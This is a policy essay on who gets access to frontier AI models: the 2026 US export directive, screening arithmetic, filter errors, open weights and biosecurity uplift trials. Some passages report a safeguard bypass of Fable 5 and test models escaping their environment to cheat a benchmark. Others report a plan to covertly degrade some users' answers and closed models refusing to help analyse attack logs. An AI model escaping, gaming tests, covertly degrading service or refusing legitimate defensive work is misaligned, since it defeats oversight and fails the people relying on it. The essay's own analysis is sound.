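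The directive came soon after and fits Leicht's prediction. So does the arrangement, reported by PYMNTS, under which OpenAI let the government approve customers for GPT-5.6. But the June order rules out compulsory licensing, and by November newer models were on public sale and Anthropic's verification programme had opened further tiers. So far, allies have faced interruptions and delays, but not the lasting exclusion he fears. Interruptions can still do lasting damage to trust, because a bank in Frankfurt now has to prepare in case it loses its best defensive tool overnight.

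RUSI asks who gets access, how and when, which helps distinguish a legitimate security review from open-ended privilege. It matters whether 30 days is the least time a cybersecurity review needs or just the period the two sides could agree on, whether the government gets the whole model or only the capability it wants to assess, and whether its access ends. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand information and evaluate models, but anyone can read about these powers in the law itself.

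Foreign users had little recourse when the directive arrived. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in June, but RUSI says they did not discuss the directive.

Some countries have responded by trying to build their own models. The European Commission has announced measures to develop European AI tools and computing infrastructure. In the UK, a group of companies that includes BAE Systems and Babcock is planning what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model, and Latin America has Latam-GPT. Leicht doubts that middle powers can build their own frontier systems today, and RUSI is also sceptical that they can become fully independent.

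Others use open models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June, according to PYMNTS.

The restrictions can't explain most of that fall, since the directive came only on 12 June. PYMNTS notes that the high cost of closed models was already driving customers away. The figures also cover only one service, whose customers may be unusually willing to switch.

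Chinese models may not stay open either. The American professor Ethan Mollick predicted that if people consider Mythos-level models dangerous, "China will also not want them to be open". A country could keep using any weights it had already downloaded, but it would fall further behind with each new model it couldn't get.

### Remedies

No single remedy deals with all these complaints.

| Remedy | Complaint it answers | Complaint it leaves |
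|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants don't know what they have to prove | The criteria themselves may be unfair |
| Independent appeal | The company judges its own decisions | The appeal body may have to apply a bad rule |
| Non-discrimination duty | A supplier can cut off a competitor | A government can still exclude foreigners |
| Expiry dates | A temporary restriction can become permanent | Each new model can bring a new restriction |
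| Subsidised access | Some users can't afford the model | Some users don't qualify or lack the staff to use it |
| Shared access for allies | A country can lose access overnight | Poorer countries have little to offer in return |

Publishing the criteria is the easiest of these. RUSI suggests starting with what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must show, and leaving formal standards for later because standards bodies are slow. Shared criteria would also help developers resist political pressure, since a company negotiating alone with the government has little leverage. But clear criteria aren't enough, because a clear rule can still shut people out, as the June directive's ban on foreign nationals did.

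Appeals must be quick to be useful. Windsurf would have gained little from a ruling six months later. When a supplier cuts off an existing customer for commercial reasons, the supplier could continue the service until the appeal is decided, because nobody has suggested that the customer is dangerous. Someone applying for a tool that writes attacks should wait for the decision, because granting access by mistake could do harm that a later ruling couldn't undo.

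Ramzanali and Wheeler want suppliers to have a duty like those that American law once imposed on railways and telegraph companies. A supplier could not cut off customers for competing with it, discriminate unjustly in price, speed or quality, or use customers' data to copy their products. This rule would have covered Windsurf. The Cursor case is harder because OpenAI said it was worried about broken contracts, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

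The duty would also have to cover shortages. If customers wanted 125 units of computing and the supplier had only 100, it could give each customer 80% of what they asked for. That would be fair to competitors, though a hospital under cyberattack might have a good claim to more.

Some remedies could help the largest companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. A rule that requires a large compliance department would keep them out, but a non-discrimination duty that applied only to the biggest suppliers would largely avoid this problem. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already forbids large platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note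 that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

Expiry dates on restrictions are less effective than they seem when models improve quickly. Suppose every new model is restricted for four months and a better one arrives every four months. Each restriction ends on time, but those excluded are always one model behind. That may be good enough for a hospital that wants to repair its software, since the older model still finds many flaws, but it is much less useful to a security firm whose competitors have the latest one.

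Subsidies help only with price. OpenAI's promised $1 billion of support may let a water utility use a model it couldn't otherwise afford, but it doesn't help an independent tester who is ineligible for the higher tiers.

Leicht proposes that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. If a company broke its promise, the host country could cut off the power and leave the company with an expensive, idle data centre. If the US government ordered the company to break its promise, the government would face angry lobbying from its own industry.

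This would give allies some leverage, but probably not fast enough, because lobbying and lawsuits take time and the June directive interrupted access immediately. RUSI cites Microsoft's promise to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe, but Microsoft could lose. The bargain also favours countries with energy and money to spare. A country with neither might do better to ask developers to scan and help repair the software its public services run on, which would protect its hospitals without anyone having to hand over the model.

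## Telling permitted users from excluded ones

A selective rule works only if someone can tell permitted users from excluded ones. A developer that wants to admit hospital technicians and keep out criminals has to know who each user is, who they are acting for and what they intend to do.

A user's identity is easier to check than whom they act for or what they intend. A person can show a passport, and a company can prove that it exists. But most people open an account with an email address and a payment card, which don't reveal their citizenship. An employer can confirm that an engineer works there, but she may also act for private clients, and a contractor may have several clients. Nobody can check intentions directly, so the developer has to infer them from the applicant's past work and requests. But a defender testing her own network may send the same request as an intruder testing someone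 else's.

A developer can check a user's identity and job more reliably than their intentions, which matter more to safety. Someone with a genuine passport and a real job may still be planning an attack. In June 2026 the US government chose a rule based on nationality, but Anthropic found that it couldn't check users' nationality either.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*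 (2026).

As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving American citizens. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

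The export rules define foreign persons broadly as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A copy of every customer's passport would therefore not have been enough to tell permitted users from excluded ones. A French engineer with permanent residence in Boston would be permitted, while her sister in Paris, with the same kind of passport, would not.

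Many users also never log in to the model themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies had to consider contractors, internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model. If an American firm's sales software sent questions to Fable 5 on behalf of an employee in Madrid, Anthropic might see only the firm's account.

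Anthropic could therefore either risk breaking the order or block permitted users along with excluded ones. Breaking export law can bring heavy penalties, while the order set no penalty for excluding too many people, so a cautious company would exclude everyone. More time would have helped only up to a point, because Anthropic put the number of people with access in the hundreds of millions, and even a nationality check that was right 99.9% of the time would misjudge 100,000 people out of every 100 million.

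For customers, a rule against some users had become a rule against all of them.

### The dispute over the trigger

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration involving a few minor, already known flaws. By 30 June it had added that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

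That is more serious than the first account suggested, but Anthropic reported that every other model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

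The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official accuses the company of being unwilling to address the government's concerns and says this led to a loss of trust. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can respond badly to a minor problem. But few people could test the government's view before it issued the directive. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that no such review was required.

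Even if the government was right about the bypass, restricting access by nationality was an odd response, because a technique that gets past a model's safeguards works for American criminals too. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards. If the government was most worried about foreign intelligence services, it could have named the countries concerned.

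### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for that worry, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country.

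A more basic difficulty is that it isn't obvious Anthropic exports anything when a Fable user sends a question to its servers and gets an answer. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States may count as an export to her home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But this rule covers only the release of the technology itself, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have this power.

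The government's best argument is that people can use a model's answers to help build another model with similar abilities, so giving them access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the rules on deemed exports don't cover the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The strength of this analogy depends on how much of a model's ability people can extract through ordinary access, which is a technical question as well as a legal one.

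On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement a week later, without conceding that it had lacked the authority to impose it.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access now depended on which organisation an employee worked for rather than on her nationality. Anthropic could check the organisation because it already knew its partners.

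The exemption didn't cover Fable 5, so for several days some organisations could use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable, the version made for the public. Officials could treat the two differently because they can approve a short list of organisations one at a time, but not every member of the public. The reported bypass also concerned Fable's safeguards, which Mythos users didn't need to get past.

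On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW cites a letter seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick explained that Anthropic had made several commitments, including to proactively look for and address security problems. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

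Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The eventual remedy, a stricter filter for users of every nationality, fits the problem much better than the original order did.

### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the model to customers the administration had approved. AsiaOne reports that there were roughly 20 at first and that OpenAI didn't name any.

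This rule was far easier to apply than the one imposed on Anthropic. Under the June directive, Anthropic would have had to identify the excluded users among all its users, most of whom it knew almost nothing about. OpenAI only had to recognise 20 customers and refuse everyone else. The rule also didn't take a service away from anyone, because the model was new.

A short list of approved customers is accurate mainly because it excludes almost everyone, including most of the people who would use the model well. It also gives great power to whoever writes the list. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing companies with "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI, which had judged that the model did not cross its own risk threshold, also said that government approval of this kind should not become the long-term default.

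OpenAI meant the preview to last only until the administration had worked out how to apply President Trump's executive order of 2 June on pre-release reviews. Trump had promised in the order that the review would be voluntary and that no licence would be compulsory, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence. Developers could reasonably doubt, after that, whether the review was fully voluntary.

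The framework for these reviews was still unpublished in September, but customer-by-customer approval did not become the norm for public models. Ordinary customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol by August, and both companies put new flagship models on general sale in November.

The June dispute also led to attempts to agree on when a bypass is serious enough to justify action. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The scale is voluntary, and the companies drafting it sell the models it would apply to. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish the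 technical features that worry it, so that every developer knows the limits before launching a model.

### Screening a million applicants

A developer that opens a restricted model to many people has to screen strangers, as Anthropic would have had to do in June. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that the screening is good enough to stop 95% of the malicious applicants while wrongly rejecting only 5% of the others.

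It therefore admits 5 malicious users and turns away 49,995 legitimate ones. Legitimate applicants so outnumber malicious ones that even a small percentage of the legitimate ones is a lot of people. Only about one in 527 rejected applicants is malicious, so the developer learns very little about a person from a rejection.

The developer can make the screening stricter or more lenient. The table adds two invented alternatives.

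| Screening | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate users turned away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Lenient: stops 80%, wrongly rejects 1% | 20 | 9,999 |
| Standard: stops 95%, wrongly rejects 5% | 5 | 49,995 |
| Strict: stops 99%, wrongly rejects 15% | 1 | 149,985 |

Tightening the screening turns away more legitimate users for each additional malicious user stopped. Moving from lenient to standard screening stops 15 more malicious users and turns away about 40,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 2,700 for each malicious user stopped. Moving from standard to strict stops only 4 more malicious users and turns away about 100,000 more legitimate ones, or 25,000 for each.

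Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one attacker can do. If each malicious user who gets in has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and these chances are independent, the overall risk is 63% without screening and 5% with standard screening. But if each has a 50% chance, standard screening only reduces the risk from near certainty to 97%. Screening is therefore much less effective against dangers that need only one capable attacker than against those that need many attempts.

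Screening is also harder to assess in practice than in this example. Legitimate applicants complain when a developer rejects them, so the developer can estimate how often it makes that mistake. Malicious applicants who get through have reason to keep quiet, so the developer may not know whether it stops 95% of malicious applicants or 50%.

### Two hundred organisations and their employees

Project Glasswing avoided screening a million people by choosing about 200 organisations. But individuals type the requests, so every partner has to give some of its staff access to the model.

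If each of 200 partners had 75 users, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier, 15,000 people would have access. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of them is malicious, the same proportion as among the applicants above. There is then a 78% chance that at least one of the 15,000 is malicious. Employers vet their staff, so the true proportion may be much lower, but even at 1 in 100,000 the chance is 14%.

Honest employees may cause most of the unauthorized access, by using a weak password, leaving an account open to a colleague, or connecting the model to a tool that other people use. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to trace every direct and indirect route to a frontier model, including coding environments and automated workflows, and to find out which staff and contractors can reach it. A large company may not have a complete list of these routes and users, and the developer depends on each partner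 to make one and keep it up to date.

People can also share accounts, resell access or use a model's answers to copy its abilities. Any of these can let someone the developer has never checked benefit from an approved account. Developers therefore keep monitoring users after admitting them, and the rule needs to cover what an account does as well as who opened it. Vetting organisations still has an advantage, because a partner can discipline an employee who misuses the model, and it is usually possible to tell from the records which account was responsible.

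### Wrongly blocked requests

Developers can use filters to infer a user's intention from the request itself. Most people then don't have to apply for access, but filtering produces errors of its own. With Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It called this a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

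The results could be absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5 passed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model the day after the launch. The filter that Anthropic added to satisfy the government and end the June dispute made things worse for programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass, because it flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

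At least these users knew what had happened. At launch, Anthropic had planned to secretly reduce the quality of Fable's answers to people who seemed to be developing rival frontier models. Researchers objected, and within about a day the company agreed to pass such requests openly to Claude Opus 4.8. A hidden restriction is worse than an open one because a person who doesn't know about it can't report a mistake and may trust a bad answer.

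Anthropic has since made its filters more precise. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the updated biology filter blocked 85% fewer harmless questions than the launch version. In November, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported the company's further claim that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing.

It isn't clear what fell by 55%. TecAdmin applies the figure to blocks on legitimate requests, while Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* applies it to how often the filters trigger. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 100 requests, 80 of them harmless and 20 dangerous, and Fable 5.2 still blocks all 20 dangerous ones. On the first reading, Fable 5.2 would block 36 harmless requests. On the second, it would block 45 requests in total, 25 of them harmless.

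Either would be a clear improvement, provided the filters haven't become weaker, since blocking less also reduces wrongful blocks. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that, by Anthropic's own assessment, the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right, the filters have become better at telling requests apart. A percentage also doesn't show which users are still wrongly blocked, and a biologist whose questions all concern viruses may have noticed little change.

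A blocked request usually does less damage than a rejected application, because the user loses one good answer but keeps the rest of the service. But businesses that build products on Fable have to set up the fallback to a weaker model themselves, so a mistake by the filter can interrupt their products for users who don't know the filter exists.

### What identity checks cost in privacy

More precise filters would reduce the need to know who users are, but a rule based on nationality increases it. Harvey (2026), in *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, expected such rules to force AI companies to adopt identity checks, controls on their own employees' access and different rules for each country.

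In the screening example, 999,900 legitimate users would have to hand over identity documents so that the developer could look for 100 malicious ones. The check might still miss the attackers, whose passports may be genuine. The developer or its contractor would then hold information valuable to thieves. A journalist or dissident may have a good reason to avoid linking her name to her questions, and requiring identification for powerful models would leave her with the weaker ones.

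A trusted body could confirm a single fact about someone, such as that she is over 18 or works for a hospital, without passing on the rest of her documents. Harvey mentions World ID, a digital identity system, as a more private solution, though he doesn't think the situation is ideal for anyone. Somebody still has to verify the fact first, and such a system can't be used to determine what the person intends.

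One clear safety benefit of identity checks is that they make it harder for someone the developer has removed to return under another name. This is a stronger reason to check people who want a model that can write attacks than to check everyone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Monitoring also reduces privacy, even for people who never apply for anything. Anthropic admits that keeping Fable users' data for 30 days causes real problems with customers. A lawyer or doctor may be unable to share confidential material on those terms. The planned system for checking data in a customer's own cloud will help banks, which have the infrastructure for it. People who use Fable at home generally don't, so Anthropic will still keep their questions for 30 days.

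## The case for giving everyone the same access

If everyone can use the same model on the same terms, its developer doesn't have to screen applicants. A tester whose firm is eight months old gets the model on the same day as her largest competitor, and nobody has to show a passport. But criminals get it too, so supporters of equal access have to show either that the benefits of wide use outweigh the harm or that restrictions wouldn't keep the model from criminals for long.

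Supporters of equal access argue that restriction concentrates power, that many users find and fix more faults than a few, that outsiders can scrutinise only the models they can use, and that comparable models will spread anyway. These arguments are separate, so someone who doubts that comparable models will spread may still be convinced that restriction concentrates power.

### Who holds the full model

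Jeremy Howard (2023) gave an early version of the argument about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, responding to proposals to license the developers of the most powerful models. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. If regulators demand such a guarantee, developers have to keep the full model to themselves and sell the public a narrow service based on it. The few people with the full model then have a large advantage over everyone else, and it grows over time because a strong model helps its owners build the next one.

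Howard thought this arrangement would be unstable as well as unfair. People who wanted power would train their own model, which he thought would cost about $100 million at the time, or steal an existing one. Others would seek senior jobs at the companies and agencies in control. He preferred to regulate how people use AI, by making users liable for the harm they cause and requiring anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it.

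The split between Mythos and Fable resembles what Howard predicted, although the public version is almost as good outside the filtered subjects. His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself has held up less well. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was only testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

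Governments can gain power from restrictions too. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials can use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease them. The June directive followed a public clash over the military use of Claude, which makes this worry plausible but doesn't prove it. Stimson also expects countries that fear losing American models to turn to Chinese ones, which would weaken the US government's influence.

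### More people looking for faults

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* calls for defenders to have models comparable to those of attackers, and the Hugging Face incident supports this position. Closed commercial models refused to help the company analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, according to Axios. Hugging Face used open models on its own machines instead. Verified access might have solved the problem, but a company can't wait for approval during an attack.

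Giving more people the model doesn't necessarily get more flaws fixed. Project Glasswing had already found flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers could patch them. If a million people had the same model, many would send duplicate reports to the tired volunteers who maintain the software.

Wide access helps more when organisations can repair their own code, as the customers of Claude Security did. A Glasswing partner is unlikely to check software that a tax office wrote for itself, but the office's programmers could scan the code and repair it the same afternoon. No developer could scan and repair the code of every such organisation.

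### What outsiders can inspect

A user of a hosted model can look for faults by testing its answers, as long as the developer permits the test and doesn't change the model halfway through. A researcher with the weights can also examine the model's internal workings, alter them, and repeat the experiment years later. The Stimson Center doubts that one company's staff will always be better at spotting faults than a large and varied community.

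However, open weights reveal less than open-source software does. Truthout points out that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also requires the complete code used to train and run the model, and detailed information about the training data. Most open-weight releases don't include these. So a researcher may be able to show that a model treats some job applicants unfairly but not explain why.

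The comparison with open-source software is also weaker for repairs. Web server owners can protect themselves from attacks that use a known flaw by installing a patch. If an open model gives dangerous advice, the developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal can keep the old one. Public scrutiny can therefore protect users from a model's mistakes, but it does much less to protect other people from its misuse.

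### If others will catch up anyway

The Stimson Center expects an open model to match Mythos's abilities within a year, and rival closed models to do so soon. It therefore wants governments to focus on resilience, such as faster patching and better intrusion detection. Instead, the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

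That is a good reason to criticise the budget, but it doesn't show that restricting models took money from defence, since a government can restrict models and fund defence at the same time. Stimson itself accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. The expected spread of a capability is mainly a reason to end a restriction once others have caught up.

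### The companies behind the open letter

Many companies benefit commercially from the open-weights letter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. One of them, Reflection, had released its own open-weight model by November.

Axios observes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Anthropic, which sells closed models, had not signed the letter when Axios reported on it. Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models, but both had signed by then, though signing didn't commit them to publishing anything.

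The letter's signatories also defend distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. They call it a widely used and legitimate technique, and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying. A company behind its competitors has more to gain from that policy than one that is ahead. Anthropic, which uses filters to try to stop distillation, has the opposite interest.

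### The same service or the same weights

Each argument works differently depending on whether everyone gets the same hosted model or the same weights.

| Argument | Same hosted model | Same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The developer can still change or end the service | The developer can't withdraw the model, but users need hardware |
| More defenders | Everyone can look for flaws, but filters block some of the work | Defenders can remove the safeguards, and so can attackers |
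| Scrutiny | Outsiders can test the answers | Outsiders can study the model, but usually not how the developer trained it |
| Spread | The developer can stop if it discovers a danger | Nobody can reverse the release |

A hosted model leaves everyone dependent on its developer, as the June shutdown showed, so someone mainly worried about concentrated power will want the weights released.

But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable. A developer can't take back published weights, so wrongly releasing a model is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it. This is a reason to offer a new model as a hosted service for a while and see what people do with it before releasing the weights, but not to wait for certainty, which will never come.

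Safeguards on open models have some value. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its open-weight model, Beam, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests, while complying with 81.5% of harmless ones. A casual user who asks Beam for something dangerous will usually not get it, but a determined user can look for an altered copy. Tom's Hardware reports that people already share "abliterated" models, open models with the refusals removed, on sites such as Hugging Face.

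### The price of using a model well

Permission to use a model is worth less to someone who can't afford to run it for long. For example, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 in computing costs and 72 hours of work.

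OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different setups, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Two mathematicians with the same permission to use Astra could get quite different results if one had $20,000 to spend and the other had $220,000. With eleven times the money, the total rose only from two solutions to five. But every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, so someone who stuck to the original limit would have missed them all. The varied setups may also have helped, so money may not explain the whole difference.

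Each successful attempt cost only $47 to $1,384, but most of the money went on failures. Nobody knew in advance which problems Astra could solve, so the main advantage of a large budget was being able to afford many failed attempts.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI, which has far more computing power than most mathematicians.

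In security work too, a large bank could pay for something like OpenAI's $1.2 million search of the Linux kernel, but a small hospital couldn't. High costs also hold back criminals with little money, but they do little to stop a hostile government.

Publishing the weights removes the developer's fee but not the cost of the hardware. Reflection says Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 250 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's working memory. Most people would have to rent a machine or use someone else's hosted version.

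Truthout concludes that open weights do little to change who owns the industry. NVIDIA dominates the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. All four have signed the open-weights letter. Large institutions also have the private data and specialists needed to adapt a model, and may use the model to monitor the people who depend on them. Users are still far from being able to replace the developer. For example, one stage of Beam's training used about 10,500 advanced chips for four weeks.

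Downloading a model makes it easier to leave a supplier, though, as Truthout points out, it gives the public no say in how companies build AI. A university that runs Beam on one company's cloud can move the model to another's. To leave Anthropic, a university that relies on Fable would have to change models.

### When one attack can kill many people

The argument that good users outnumber bad ones works when defenders can repair the damage or when each attack does limited harm. Suppose defenders stop 99 out of 100 attacks. The benefits of wide access may easily outweigh the harm if the remaining attack empties a company's bank account, but probably not if it starts a pandemic.

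Giving defenders the same model as attackers doesn't solve this problem, because defense takes longer. A model may help scientists design a vaccine within days, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to millions of people, while an attacker has to succeed only once. Giving the model to ten thousand more well-meaning biologists might speed up the design, but it would do much less to speed up clinical trials and manufacturing.

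Howard suggests securing dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, instead of restricting models. This is sensible, since someone who wants to make a virus needs materials as well as advice. But AI may also weaken these controls. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight frontier models on practical biology tasks, including one on getting past the screening of DNA orders. It compared the results with 175 hours of work by human experts and found that the models matched or exceeded the experts overall. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents beat the median expert on the screening task.

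Governments have begun to invest in better defences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will work on medicines, vaccines and preventing misuse, but it can't protect anyone immediately.

### Marginal risk

How much danger a release adds depends on what attackers can already do. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools allow:

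*Marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't*

A new model's marginal risk is low if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or an older open model, even when the new model's answers look alarming. Supporters of open weights use this reasoning to argue that critics should compare a model with the alternatives instead of assuming that closed systems are safer. Closed developers use it too. In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 by comparing it with other models.

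Supporters of restriction can accept the definition and reach the opposite conclusion. When a model is the first to have a dangerous ability, nearly all of its risk may be marginal. They can also object to measuring each release only against the last one, because small increases add up. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1% and each new open model added 0.4 percentage points, a rule that permits any release adding less than half a point would allow ten in a row, and the yearly chance would rise to 5%.

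A similar problem arises when several companies are about to release comparable models. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, because the others will release theirs anyway. But the public would be safer if none of them did. Marginal risk is therefore a better guide for one company acting alone than for a government that can make rules for all of them.

The benefits of releasing a model, like the risks, should be judged against what existing tools already provide. If those tools already give attackers everything the new model offers, they may give defenders most of it too. Someone who claims that a release adds almost nothing for attackers and a great deal for defenders has to explain the difference. One good explanation is that defenders obey the law, so a hospital may be unwilling to use a stolen or altered model that a criminal would run.

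### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best way to measure marginal risk is to give some people a model and compare them with people who have only the existing tools. This was worth trying in biology because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems. But answering questions is different from getting an experiment to work.

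Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block many biology questions.

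The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that we can conclude very little from the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

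The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting many more people to succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

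The trial was easier than real life in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But it may have understated the danger, because it tested novices using models from mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview. A trained biologist is better able to recognise bad advice and ask useful follow-up questions.

### What later studies found

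Results from computer-based tasks are more worrying. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. None of the tasks required hands-on work such as keeping cells alive, which may explain much of the difference from the laboratory trial.

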